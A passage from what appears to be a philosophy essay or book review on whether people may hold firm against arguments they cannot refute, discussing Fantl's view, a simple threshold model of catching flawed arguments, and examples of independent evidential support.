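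The harm done by holding firm depends on how often people are right when they feel sure. Suppose a reader holds many beliefs with equal confidence and meets an argument against each one, which is flawed if the belief is true and correct if it is false. The reader never finds fault with a correct argument, and must either accept all the arguments they can't fault or hold firm against all of them. A reader who catches 5% of flawed arguments ends up with more true beliefs by holding firm if more than about 51% of their beliefs were true at the start. For a reader who catches 99%, the threshold is about 99%. (If d is the share of flawed arguments the reader catches, the threshold is 1/(2 − d).) This supports Fantl's claim about novices. But if only a fifth of a novice's confident beliefs on some subject are true, holding firm preserves four errors for every truth, and the novice can't tell from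 confidence alone whether this is the case.

### Support that does not depend on the same reasoning

Barnes had good reason to hold firm against the argument about the two water pipes, whose conclusion would have allowed a perpetual motion machine. Centuries of failed attempts to build one are evidence against that conclusion, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's skill in applying Bernoulli's principle. Voevodsky's confidence, by contrast, rested on a long technical proof, and the counterexample was also difficult mathematics, so doubts about whether he could judge such work applied to both.

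Fantl accepts that the novice claim fails when a belief and the attack on it rest on the same kind of evidence. Someone who believes that no mammal has 37 legs only because nobody has ever seen one can't dismiss seeing one while still relying on the earlier lack of sightings. A reader of the historian's fifty pages may be in the same position. If they accept the standard account only because last year's fifty-page book in its favour also seemed flawless, distrusting the new book means distrusting the old one too. A reader who relies instead on several specialists who dated different sites by different methods can keep much more of their confidence.

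Such support can be less independent than it looks. The specialists may all have used the same pottery sequence, and the historian may argue that it is wrong. The reader then has to find out whether other evidence supports the specialists' dates. That question is narrower than whether the whole argument is correct, and a specialist could answer it.

Fantl grants that some arguments destroy knowledge and that people may misjudge whether they know something in the first place. Ballantyne and the reviewer grant that being unable to refute an argument does not by itself destroy a person's knowledge. They still disagree with Fantl about people who don't know what the experts think. The reviewer gives the example of the logical law that no statement is both true and false, which the logician Graham Priest disputes. Many people could not fault Priest's argument and would still know that the law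 holds. On Fantl's account, they can know this because the law seems obvious and they are not logicians. The reviewer thinks they would lose this knowledge unless they also had reason to believe that most logicians reject the argument.
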